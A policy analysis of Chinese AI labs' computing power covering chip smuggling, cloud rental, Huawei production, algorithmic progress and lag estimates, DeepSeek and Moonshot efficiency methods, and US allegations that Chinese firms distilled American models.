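No comparable estimate exists for Alibaba and ByteDance. Moonshot is somewhere between them and the other start-ups, because Alibaba is one of its largest investors and supplies its compute. According to the Bloomberg story, the 20,000 chips behind K3 were a substantial part of Moonshot's capacity. Half a year earlier, at the end of 2025, xAI had the equivalent of roughly 660,000 H100s, so Moonshot's cluster was about 3 percent of that size.

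The shortage is partly due to a lack of money. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. They would probably have bought fewer chips than their US rivals even without export controls.

### The country's share

The earlier shares, 10 percent of the world's AI compute for China and 72 percent for the United States, come from customs records and include Chinese-made chips. Another Epoch AI count, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Google alone owned about 25 percent.

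Smuggling probably explains most of the gap between the ownership count and higher estimates of China's computing power. The ownership count leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would do the same arithmetic. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which China's legally acquired and domestically made chips accounted for 1 million to 1.2 million. Adding Epoch's central estimate of 660,000 for smuggled chips brings China's share to about 9 percent.

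Other estimates are close to these. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at 11 percent when it measures compute by electricity use, which favors a country with less efficient chips. A White House report puts the US share at 74 percent (Osmonbekov 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). Several of these estimates draw on Epoch's data, so they aren't independent confirmation. The Federal Reserve (2026), which also used Epoch's data, warned that its figures for Chinese computing clusters are lower bounds because the country's infrastructure is opaque.

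The table shows how much each channel supplied or could supply.

| Channel | H100-equivalents | Weakness of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| H20s bought lawfully, 2024 to April 2025 | About 220,000 | Understates their value for running finished models |
| Nvidia chips smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Depends on a guess about undetected cases |
| Huawei chips made in 2026 | About 880,000 | Peak speed on paper; half the chips lack fast memory |
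| Chips for rent abroad | 670,000 to 9 million | Nobody knows how many Chinese firms used |

### Chips bought lawfully

Chinese labs kept using Nvidia's H800 long after Washington banned its export to China. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, and Moonshot used a cluster of them for Kimi K2, according to InfoQ (2025). K2 came out in July 2025, 21 months after the ban.

China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 license requirement, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). These well over a million chips could together do only as much arithmetic as about 220,000 H100s. They added little training capacity directly, but using them to serve customers freed stronger chips for training.

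The H200 could have added more to China's computing power than any other lawful purchase. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million of them in 2026 would have given China more AI compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Far fewer arrived, but the roughly 600,000 reported to be in Hong Kong in November would, if the number is right, equal about a third of China's total compute at the end of 2025.

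### Smuggled chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch estimated the total in two ways. First, it added up known allegations of chips leaving the legal supply chain, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, discounted claims that might be false, and scaled the result up for undetected smuggling. It assumed that journalists and prosecutors detect about a quarter of smuggling, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by what each probably sells in a year, which gave 700,000. Epoch combined the two results to reach its estimate of 660,000.

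The total for known cases is less solid than it looks, because two cases make up almost 90 percent of it. In one, US prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers through a front company. The prosecutors state explicitly in the indictment that $510 million worth reached China, and claim more loosely that most of the rest did too. The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The evidence of diversion is the missing 50,000, and it comes from Bloomberg's reporting, not from a prosecution. Without these two cases, only about 30,000 H100-equivalents remain.

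Other estimates are similar, but they share assumptions. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, built on that figure to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch's dealer model closely follows the CNAS model.

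Trade statistics are a better check because they don't depend on anyone getting caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Trade records also disagree for reasons other than smuggling, and some of these servers may be the same ones that Megaspeed or Supermicro's employees allegedly diverted. Still, Malaysia is only one of several routes, which suggests that the low end of Epoch's range is closer to a minimum than a central estimate.

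CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* counts six news outlets that independently found large-scale smuggling in 2024. One broker told reporters about a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, which he said was so large that Nvidia sent its own staff to check the installation. These reports make it hard to defend the position of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who has maintained that there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Jeffrey Kessler of BIS has also contradicted Huang, according to Quartz.

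National estimates don't show which labs got the chips. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that Moonshot signed a deal for 32 servers with B300s, Nvidia Blackwell chips that the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies. Moonshot disputes the documents. Such servers normally hold eight chips each, so the deal would cover about 256 chips, a tiny addition to the 20,000 from Alibaba.

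### Rented chips

Renting is the least visible source of computing power and possibly the largest. American cloud companies own about 16 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could have access to between 670,000 and 9 million of these, excluding what American labs rent. The upper figure is what might be available, and there is no evidence that Chinese firms use anything near it. Even the lower figure would add about a third to the computing power China had at home.

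Information about actual computing use is limited to individual companies. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the analyst Dylan Patel named ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud providers. He also pointed to Malaysia, which was adding about three gigawatts of data centers within a few years, roughly Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024.

Moonshot's overseas dealings are better documented than most. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused it of acquiring servers with GB300s, another Blackwell product, and of using GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026)). A person familiar with the company told Bloomberg that it had a channel for Blackwells in Southeast Asia, but didn't say whether Moonshot rented or bought them. Only buying would have broken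 the rules at the time. The difference hardly matters for estimating K3's compute, and nobody has published how many chips were involved.

Moonshot then sought more Blackwells for Kimi K4, a significantly larger model than K3, according to Chen (2026) in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*. By early November it was approaching European cloud companies, Hess (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*. Later that month it dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwells in an Indonesian data center after Washington announced the new rental rule (The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*). At about $40,000 a chip, $150 million would buy fewer than 4,000 B300s, though it would rent more of them for a limited time.

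### Huawei's chips

The telecommunications company Huawei designs Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, Huawei made about 800,000 of them in 2025 and should make about 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. The gap in computing power is much larger because each Ascend is weaker. Huawei's 2026 output should come to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. That would still be a large addition for China, equal on paper to nearly half the compute the country had at the end of 2025.

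Fast memory is the tightest limit on production. In 2025, Huawei relied on smuggled parts and a stockpile of foreign memory that Chinese firms built up before the December 2024 ban. Chinese firms had more than ten million memory stacks, enough for one to two million Ascends, and Epoch expects them to run out in 2026. Chinese memory makers can supply enough for only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips in Huawei's 2026 output. Half of that output, 750,000 chips, is the 950PR, which uses slower memory and is better suited to reading a user's prompt than to writing the reply. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

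Manufacturing is the other limit. TSMC made many of the processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) in Huawei's best 2025 chip. Huawei now depends on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, which lacks the most advanced chipmaking machines because of the export controls. SMIC fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does with its current process. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, so Huawei made the dies in its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, smaller to get more working ones. The Ascend 950 does about half as much arithmetic per second as the H100, which began shipping four years earlier.

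Huawei tries to compensate by wiring more chips together. One of its largest sites, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, held about 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, up from 19,000 a year earlier (Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*). That is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center, but about four times the raw computing power of the cluster on which Moonshot reportedly trained K3.

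DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, the version with fast memory, at another site in Inner Mongolia (Channel Insider, *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center*, 2026). Epoch expects Huawei to make about 320,000 of them in 2026, so DeepSeek would take about half of that year's output of Huawei's best chips unless delivery stretches well into 2027.

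### Has anyone trained a leading model on Chinese chips?

The obstacle to training on Chinese chips is now software rather than quantity. Running at a third of its peak speed, Horinger's first building could have done the estimated 4.4 × 10^24 operations used to train GLM-4.6 in about eight days. But software for Huawei's Ascend chips is less mature than Nvidia's, and engineers have to work around faults that Nvidia's customers rarely meet. When DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Ascends, it couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

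By mid-2025, only two of the models that CNAS counted as developed exclusively in China had been trained on Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes a later stage, when Chinese chips were already running popular finished models and starting to be used for training.

The evidence that Z.ai trained a flagship language model wholly on Chinese chips is weak. Z.ai said it trained GLM-Image, an image generator released in January 2026, that way, but this is a much smaller job than training a flagship language model. Some press reports said the same of GLM-5, which followed in February, but the company's own announcement was about using Chinese chips to run the finished model.

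Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a bolder claim by Meituan, a food delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. The number of chips is plausible. If each had half an H100's computing power, the cluster would have been slightly more powerful than the one reported for K3. But even if Meituan finished the run on Chinese chips, they may have slowed training or made the model worse, and the model was not among the Chinese record-holders on Epoch's index.

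### Less compute, but never none

Where the hardware is known, the Chinese models that came closest to the frontier trained on Nvidia chips: DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and Kimi K2 on H800s, and K3 probably on H200s. Their lags are therefore those of developers that together had perhaps a tenth of the world's compute, shared very unevenly, and kept getting American chips through various routes. These lags can't be used to estimate how far behind a lab would fall with only Ascend chips, because no leading lab has been in that position.

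The record is also a poor guide to how much each extra chip helps. Comparing labs would require knowing how many chips each one had, and the largest uncertainties in those counts come from smuggling and rental. A short lag for Moonshot could mean that it used 20,000 chips very well or that it had many more.

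## How did Chinese labs get so close with less computing power?

Chinese labs needed less computing power mostly because they reached each level of capability later. The compute needed to reach a given level falls several-fold every year, so a lab that repeats last year's result needs a fraction of the compute the first lab used. Chinese engineers also found their own ways to save compute and published most of them.

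### Last year's result gets cheaper

Researchers use the term *algorithmic progress* for improvements in model design, training methods and data that reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. They usually measure it by how much that compute falls each year, and their estimates vary widely.

The older estimates cover only *pretraining*, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) finds that from 2012 to 2023 the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year.

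*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also counts gains made after pretraining, and its central estimate is a sixfold fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. It uses three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained in several sizes with a single recipe, to measure how much capability extra compute adds within a generation. It attributes the rest of the improvement at the frontier to algorithms. The estimates from the three generations vary widely (about fivefold, fourfold and twentyfold), and the full range runs from no fall to a 50-fold one.

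For a lab trying to catch up, the relevant rate is how quickly the least compute known to match an old result falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tracks the least compute anyone had used to reach each score on Artificial Analysis's index. The median fall is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is nearly 60-fold. One commenter objected that the results for single capability levels range from twofold to almost 30,000-fold, and that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the tests. The post's author settled on about 20-fold, with a range of two to 200, which is fairly close to the 13-fold or so implied by the commenter's own forecast for the following year.

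Training GPT-4 took about 21 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek V3, released 21 months later, took 3.4 × 10^24, about a sixth as many. If V3 had only equaled GPT-4, the compute needed to reach that level would have fallen 2.8-fold a year.

But V3 also scored higher, at 132 on Epoch AI's index against GPT-4's 126. On the Rosetta Stone estimates, converted to that index, ten times the compute with unchanged methods adds about nine points. V3's 6.5-point lead is equivalent to roughly another fivefold increase in compute. Including this, the compute needed to reach a given score fell about 31-fold in 21 months, or sevenfold a year, close to the sixfold trend.

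### How long should the lag be?

Suppose a leader reaches some capability with compute C, and the amount needed falls k-fold a year. After t years it takes C / k^t. A follower that can afford only C / n gets there when k^t = n, so the expected lag is

t = log n / log k years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (k) | Lag if the follower has 1/4 of the compute | 1/10 | 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15 months | 25 months | 30 months |
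| 6-fold | 9 months | 15 months | 19 months |
| 20-fold | 6 months | 9 months | 11 months |

Qwen3-Max's training run used an estimated quarter of the compute of GPT-5's, and Kimi K2 Thinking's used an estimated sixteenth. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would be expected to lag by 15 months. That is about twice the seven-month average lag Epoch found, and well beyond the lag of most strong Chinese releases.

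Part of the discrepancy comes from treating the follower's compute as fixed. The compute DeepSeek used for its flagship training runs grew nearly threefold in the 16 months from V3 to V4 Pro, or about 2.2-fold a year. If the follower's compute grows g-fold a year, the lag becomes log n / (log k + log g), which shortens it from 15 months to 11.

The formula also measures the gap between the ends of two training runs, while the published lags measure the gap between releases. OpenAI and Anthropic have held some models back for about four to seven months after training. If the Chinese lab takes a month to release its own model, an 11-month gap between training runs would become a gap of roughly four and a half to eight months between releases, which is about what evaluators have observed.

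So the ordinary fall in compute requirements can account for a lag of this size without any special Chinese efficiency. I treat this only as a consistency check, because the rate of that fall is so uncertain. If requirements fell 50-fold a year, a lab with a tenth of the compute would be seven months behind, and if they did not fall at all, it would never catch up.

The value of k may also differ between labs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer (the network design behind all current language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both depend on scale, so a lab with small training runs gets less from them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is more skeptical, and argues that much of the measured gain comes from tuning for a particular setup,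 which has a ceiling and can't compound year after year.

DeepSeek's R1 doesn't fit the formula. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took 4 × 10^25. Under the formula, a tenfold gap should have meant a lag of about a year, but R1 came one to four months after the American models it most closely matched.

The likely explanation is that the new part of o1, the reinforcement learning OpenAI added to GPT-4o, took comparatively little compute, so DeepSeek's shortage barely slowed the company down. Epoch's guess for o1 assumes that nearly all the compute went into GPT-4o, which was already eight months old when R1 came out. Advances that need little compute spread much faster than those that come from training larger models.

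### What the engineers changed

**Mixture of experts.** An ordinary, "dense" network uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into many small sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, so it has far more parameters than a dense model that needs the same computation per token.

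DeepSeek reported that training its V2 model took 42.5 percent fewer chip-hours per trillion tokens than training its earlier dense model of 67 billion parameters, and that V2 performed better. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters at a time. Alibaba says it took less than a tenth of the chip-hours to train that its dense 32-billion-parameter model did, and that the two are similar in quality.

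The design places experts on different chips, which must exchange data constantly. Export controls made this harder because the H800 had a slowed interconnect. DeepSeek's engineers set aside part of each chip to manage the traffic and scheduled transfers to overlap with the calculations.

DeepSeek's "multi-head latent attention" reduces the memory a model needs to run. Attention is the step in which a model calculates which parts of the earlier text matter for the next token. To avoid repeating work, the chip keeps a record of every earlier token in fast memory, and with long texts this record becomes enormous. DeepSeek's method stores a compressed version, which in V2 was 93 percent smaller than the record in DeepSeek's older dense model. This saves little in training but makes the finished model much cheaper to serve, which frees chips for other uses.

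DeepSeek-V3.2 went further by having each token attend to about 2,000 selected earlier tokens instead of all of them. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs had reduced the complexity of the attention calculation "by an order of magnitude" because they had less compute. Z.ai then built DeepSeek's method into GLM-5.

**Low precision.** Most labs trained with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic in 8 bits. An H800 can process 8-bit numbers up to twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and they take half the memory. In DeepSeek's tests, the model's error in predicting text rose by less than 0.25 percent. The lower precision reduces chip-hours but not the operation count, because 8-bit and 16-bit operations are counted the same.

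Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* adds multi-token prediction to the list of DeepSeek's techniques. The model is trained to predict the token after next as well as the next one. By DeepSeek's own measurement, this lets the finished model generate text about 1.8 times as fast.

DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base model, using problems with checkable answers. During training, the accuracy of an experimental version that saw no worked examples rose from about 16 percent to 71 percent on a competition mathematics test.

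The usual reinforcement learning method trains a second network alongside the model to judge how well each attempt is going. DeepSeek's method, GRPO, drops that network and scores each answer against the average of a group of answers to the same question. DeepSeek later put the cost of this stage at $294,000, on top of the cost of training V3, the base model. This small additional expense produced a gain that would otherwise have required a much larger base model.

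On longer tasks, some attempts take far longer than others, and chips sit idle waiting for them. Z.ai wrote software called slime that keeps generating attempts while it updates the model.

**Moonshot's optimizer.** An optimizer is the rule that decides how to adjust each parameter after each batch of text. The standard one, AdamW, sizes the adjustment for every parameter separately. Muon, which the American researcher Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats each table of parameters as a whole and evens out the adjustment, so that rarely used directions in the table get larger updates. Moonshot worked out how to use Muon on large models and reported that it needed about 52 percent as many operations as AdamW for the same result. Moonshot then trained Kimi K2 this way on 15.5 trillion tokens.

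That halving is the clearest single reduction in compute on this list. With requirements falling sixfold a year, a twofold advantage is, by the formula, equivalent to four to five months of progress for as long as rivals don't have it. But Moonshot published the method in February 2025, so rivals could adopt it at once.

### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek's best-known figure is the cost of V3, about $5.6 million, which it calculated by multiplying 2.788 million H800 chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pretraining took nearly all of those hours and ran for a little under two months on 2,048 chips.

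DeepSeek-V3's reported GPU-hours are plausible. Training took 3.4 × 10^24 operations, which over those hours works out to about a third of the H800's peak 16-bit speed, a normal rate for a large run.

DeepSeek's report said that the $5.6 million figure excluded earlier research and test runs. The figure also left out salaries, data and the purchase of the chips, which at an assumed $30,000 each would have cost about $60 million. Nor did it cover R1's reinforcement learning, which came later. Since labs use most of their research compute for experiments, the full cost of developing V3 was probably several times $5.6 million. The multiple is hard to estimate even for companies that disclose their accounts. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* notes that chips sit idle more during experiments than during a final run, so a dollar spent on experiments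 buys fewer operations.

In September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency alleged that training on American models' outputs had allowed DeepSeek to understate its training cost. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless". Even if the agencies are right, the number of chip-hours DeepSeek used would be the same. Their objection is that others had already paid for part of the work.

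The $5.6 million cost of DeepSeek V3's final training run should be compared with the cost of one American model's final run. In early 2025, many people mistakenly compared it with an American company's annual budget. V3 was cheap compared with a single American run, but not extraordinarily cheap for a model of its date.

### The advantages of coming second

Knowing that something can be done makes it much easier to do. According to Epoch AI, several labs had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's release of o1, sometimes with several times less training compute. Epoch also cites a small academic team that rebuilt most of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and before the details were public. The copy scored 80 percent on one accuracy measure, compared with 90 percent for the original, and may have used about half the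 compute.

When an advance requires a new base model, even a lab that fully understood the American model on the day it came out would need a new training run, which Epoch estimates takes about three months. That is roughly the minimum lag in such cases. K3.1 Pro could have a shorter lag because Moonshot was only training K3 further.

Chinese labs can also draw on each other's work. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* relays an off-the-record account from people in the industry that DeepSeek supplies a strong open base model and the other labs close the remaining gap with further training. The claim that Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 are "built on" DeepSeek's models is unverified. Their design, which resembles V3's, probably is, but their parameters are not, since Moonshot pretrained K2 from scratch. The account also fits 2026 poorly, because Z.ai's and Moonshot's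 April flagships came out before DeepSeek's V4 Pro and scored at least as well.

According to the same account, an American lab might pay a vendor about $10 million for a set of expert-labeled examples and get one or two months of exclusive use. A Chinese lab then buys part of the set for $1 million to $2 million. If this is common, some of the lag is the exclusivity period plus the time to train. Nobody has documented the practice publicly, so I wouldn't put much weight on it.

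A lab that is catching up can also focus on fewer products. DeepSeek has put most of its effort into language models, while OpenAI has also been building image, video and voice products. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, argues that Chinese labs also focus slightly more on benchmark scores, because investors and users judge them on keeping up. On this view, closed models tend to be more robust and more useful in practice than open models with similar scores. If so, part of the Chinese labs' apparent efficiency comes from their focus on benchmarks.

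Talent is a weaker advantage for Chinese labs than people often assume. Their engineers are good enough to do all of the above, and they cost less. Epoch estimates that junior researchers earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year at DeepSeek and around $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic. But the higher American pay also draws researchers away, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

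A lab following the frontier should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its research compute on final training runs. Epoch AI found that MiniMax's spending fits this pattern and Z.ai's doesn't, but this is too few companies to settle the question.

Following the US frontier may be getting harder. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, Lambert writes that the valuable ingredients are now the simulated environments where agents practice, which are much easier to hide than a model's answers. He expects large gaps in fields such as law and health care, where the relevant material isn't on the public web.

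### More efficient, or later on the same curve?

If Chinese labs use less compute only because they build their models later, those models should need about as much compute as American models of the same date and ability. If the labs are more efficient, their models should need less.

DeepSeek's V3 supports the explanation that Chinese labs needed less computing power because they trained their models later. It implies that compute requirements fell sevenfold a year, against a trend of about sixfold. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the same argument in January 2025. He put the normal fall in costs at about fourfold a year and said that V3 was no better than that trend predicted. He runs a competitor and was arguing for export controls in the same essay, but the figures support his argument.

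Kimi K2 Thinking, by contrast, scored higher than its compute would predict. GPT-5 used an estimated 16 times as much compute, which should be worth about 11 points on Epoch's index, at nine points per tenfold increase. K2 Thinking came out three months later, and better algorithms should have narrowed the gap by about two points, to nine. The actual gap was five points, as if Moonshot had needed about a third of the compute that the trend implies.

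The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, and if the true figure were a third as large, Moonshot's advantage would disappear. Some of that advantage could also come from learning from American models' outputs, which Epoch considers the most convincing explanation of how a lab short of compute could gain on one with plenty.

The comparison with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also mildly favors the Chinese labs, because that model came out seven months after R1 and only matched it, using slightly more training compute. But OpenAI designed it to be cheap to run on a single chip and probably didn't try to minimize training compute.

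The steady lag seems to me better evidence that Chinese labs build on the leaders' discoveries than a comparison of any two models. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, counting only the compute a company uses for research. With equal staff and a tenth of the research compute, a lab would progress at about 35 percent of the leader's speed. If Chinese labs had to discover everything themselves, they would fall further behind every year. They haven't, so a large part of their progress must come from what the leaders discover first. Lambert expected the margin to grow and calls it surprising that it didn't.

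Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that a tenfold gap in compute is probably too large to close completely, though it acknowledged that its evidence was limited. It examined whether each possible source of efficiency helps a lab with little compute more than a lab with a lot. New ideas probably don't, because testing them takes compute and the biggest ones (transformers, reasoning models) came from Google and OpenAI. Copying helps somewhat, but American labs also copy DeepSeek.

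Chinese labs appear to be very good at following the same trend as US labs, and they may get modestly more out of a final training run.

### What does training compute still measure?

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, added that outside estimates had typically been too high and that algorithmic progress had been the main driver of recent growth in capabilities. In the Rosetta Stone estimates, algorithms account for a smaller share, a little over half of the frontier's yearly gain.

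The disclosure makes the gap in computing power for final training runs look smaller than many people assumed. DeepSeek V4 Pro took about 10^25 operations to train, and most of the year's Claude models took at most about ten times as many. The 20,000-chip cluster reported for Kimi K3 could complete 10^26 operations in just under six months if its chips were H200s running at a third of their peak speed.

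Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. But the word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov replied there that the statement is consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable and probably Opus 5.5, having used more. Chinese labs are trying to match those models.

Kaplan's data also show that pretraining alone explains little of the difference in capability between models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Reinforcement learning accounted for the differences in scores in both cases.

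A company's final training run can shrink while its advantage grows. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* estimates that GPT-5's run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, though OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion that year. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. It is valuable largely because it lets a lab test more ideas and run more copies of its best model, and neither use is counted in a released model's training compute.

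Regulators have relied on that count. The diffusion framework controlled the weights of closed models starting at 10^26 operations, so by Kaplan's account it would not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026.

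## How much of their progress came from American models?

Estimates of how much American models have shortened the Chinese lag range from almost nothing to nine months, and the evidence best fits a few months. The size matters because this help would shrink if American labs closed off access or slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish US-derived capabilities from homegrown ones, which come from domestic compute, talent and data. Their US-derived group includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning staff and the help Chinese developers get from using American models.

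Nobody has quantified most of these. There is at least one known case of espionage. In 2024, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Distillation is the best documented, and tilmanr and Schaeffer single it out because it may matter a great deal and American companies can do something about it.

### How distillation works

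Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In the strict version, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. Companies don't show customers those probabilities, so the student of a commercial model learns from the teacher's text instead (Lambert, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Interconnects). Researchers call such text synthetic data, and Lambert considers it arguably their most useful tool for improving models day to day. According to the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先*, the most valuable text is probably a record of a strong model working through a long task, such as reading code, trying a fix, failing and trying something else.

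### What the Americans allege

In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, circulated a memo accusing China-based actors of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba.

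On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory dates the campaigns from late 2024 and lists which American models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. The agencies put the value of the extracted capabilities in the billions. Their strongest claim, which CyberScoop quotes, is that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

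In October, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy group, compiled Anthropic's figures in a report and its online companion, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. They total at least 44.8 million exchanges through roughly 49,000 accounts.

| Company | Claude exchanges, by Anthropic's count |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
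| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

SCSP labels all of these counts as allegations from the provider, which nobody has independently verified. They are minimums and cover different periods. The only evidence for them is the logs of Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies. There is better independent evidence that the practice exists. Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese documents and found that it had spread from university laboratories to industrial operations, according to Radar Digital's *China expands use of US AI models for training*. In one document, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University describe starting from about 5,000 examples produced by OpenAI's o1 and building 10,750 training examples to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

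China's foreign ministry called the federal accusations groundless and credited the country's AI progress to "high-level scientific and technological self-reliance", Osmonbekov reports. The companies have not publicly confirmed the details of Anthropic's account, according to 祁. Fudan University (2026) published a more political reading of the White House memo, in which Washington aims to keep access to frontier AI and the competition around it in line with American interests.

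Distillation isn't inherently illegal, although OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its models' responses to build competitors. Prominent American developers also now build products on Chinese open models, as *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes.

US officials also accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. Researchers interviewed for Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, criticized the lack of evidence, and some pointed to the model's own technical innovations. Even OpenAI's Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*).

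### What the scale of the copying can show

Much of the agencies' case that distillation is central rests on its scale, which they describe as billions of tokens across millions of exchanges. Even 100 billion tokens would be less than 1 percent of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2. But the Shanghai researchers considered roughly 10,000 examples worth training on, so a small amount of text could still matter a good deal if used at the right stage of training.

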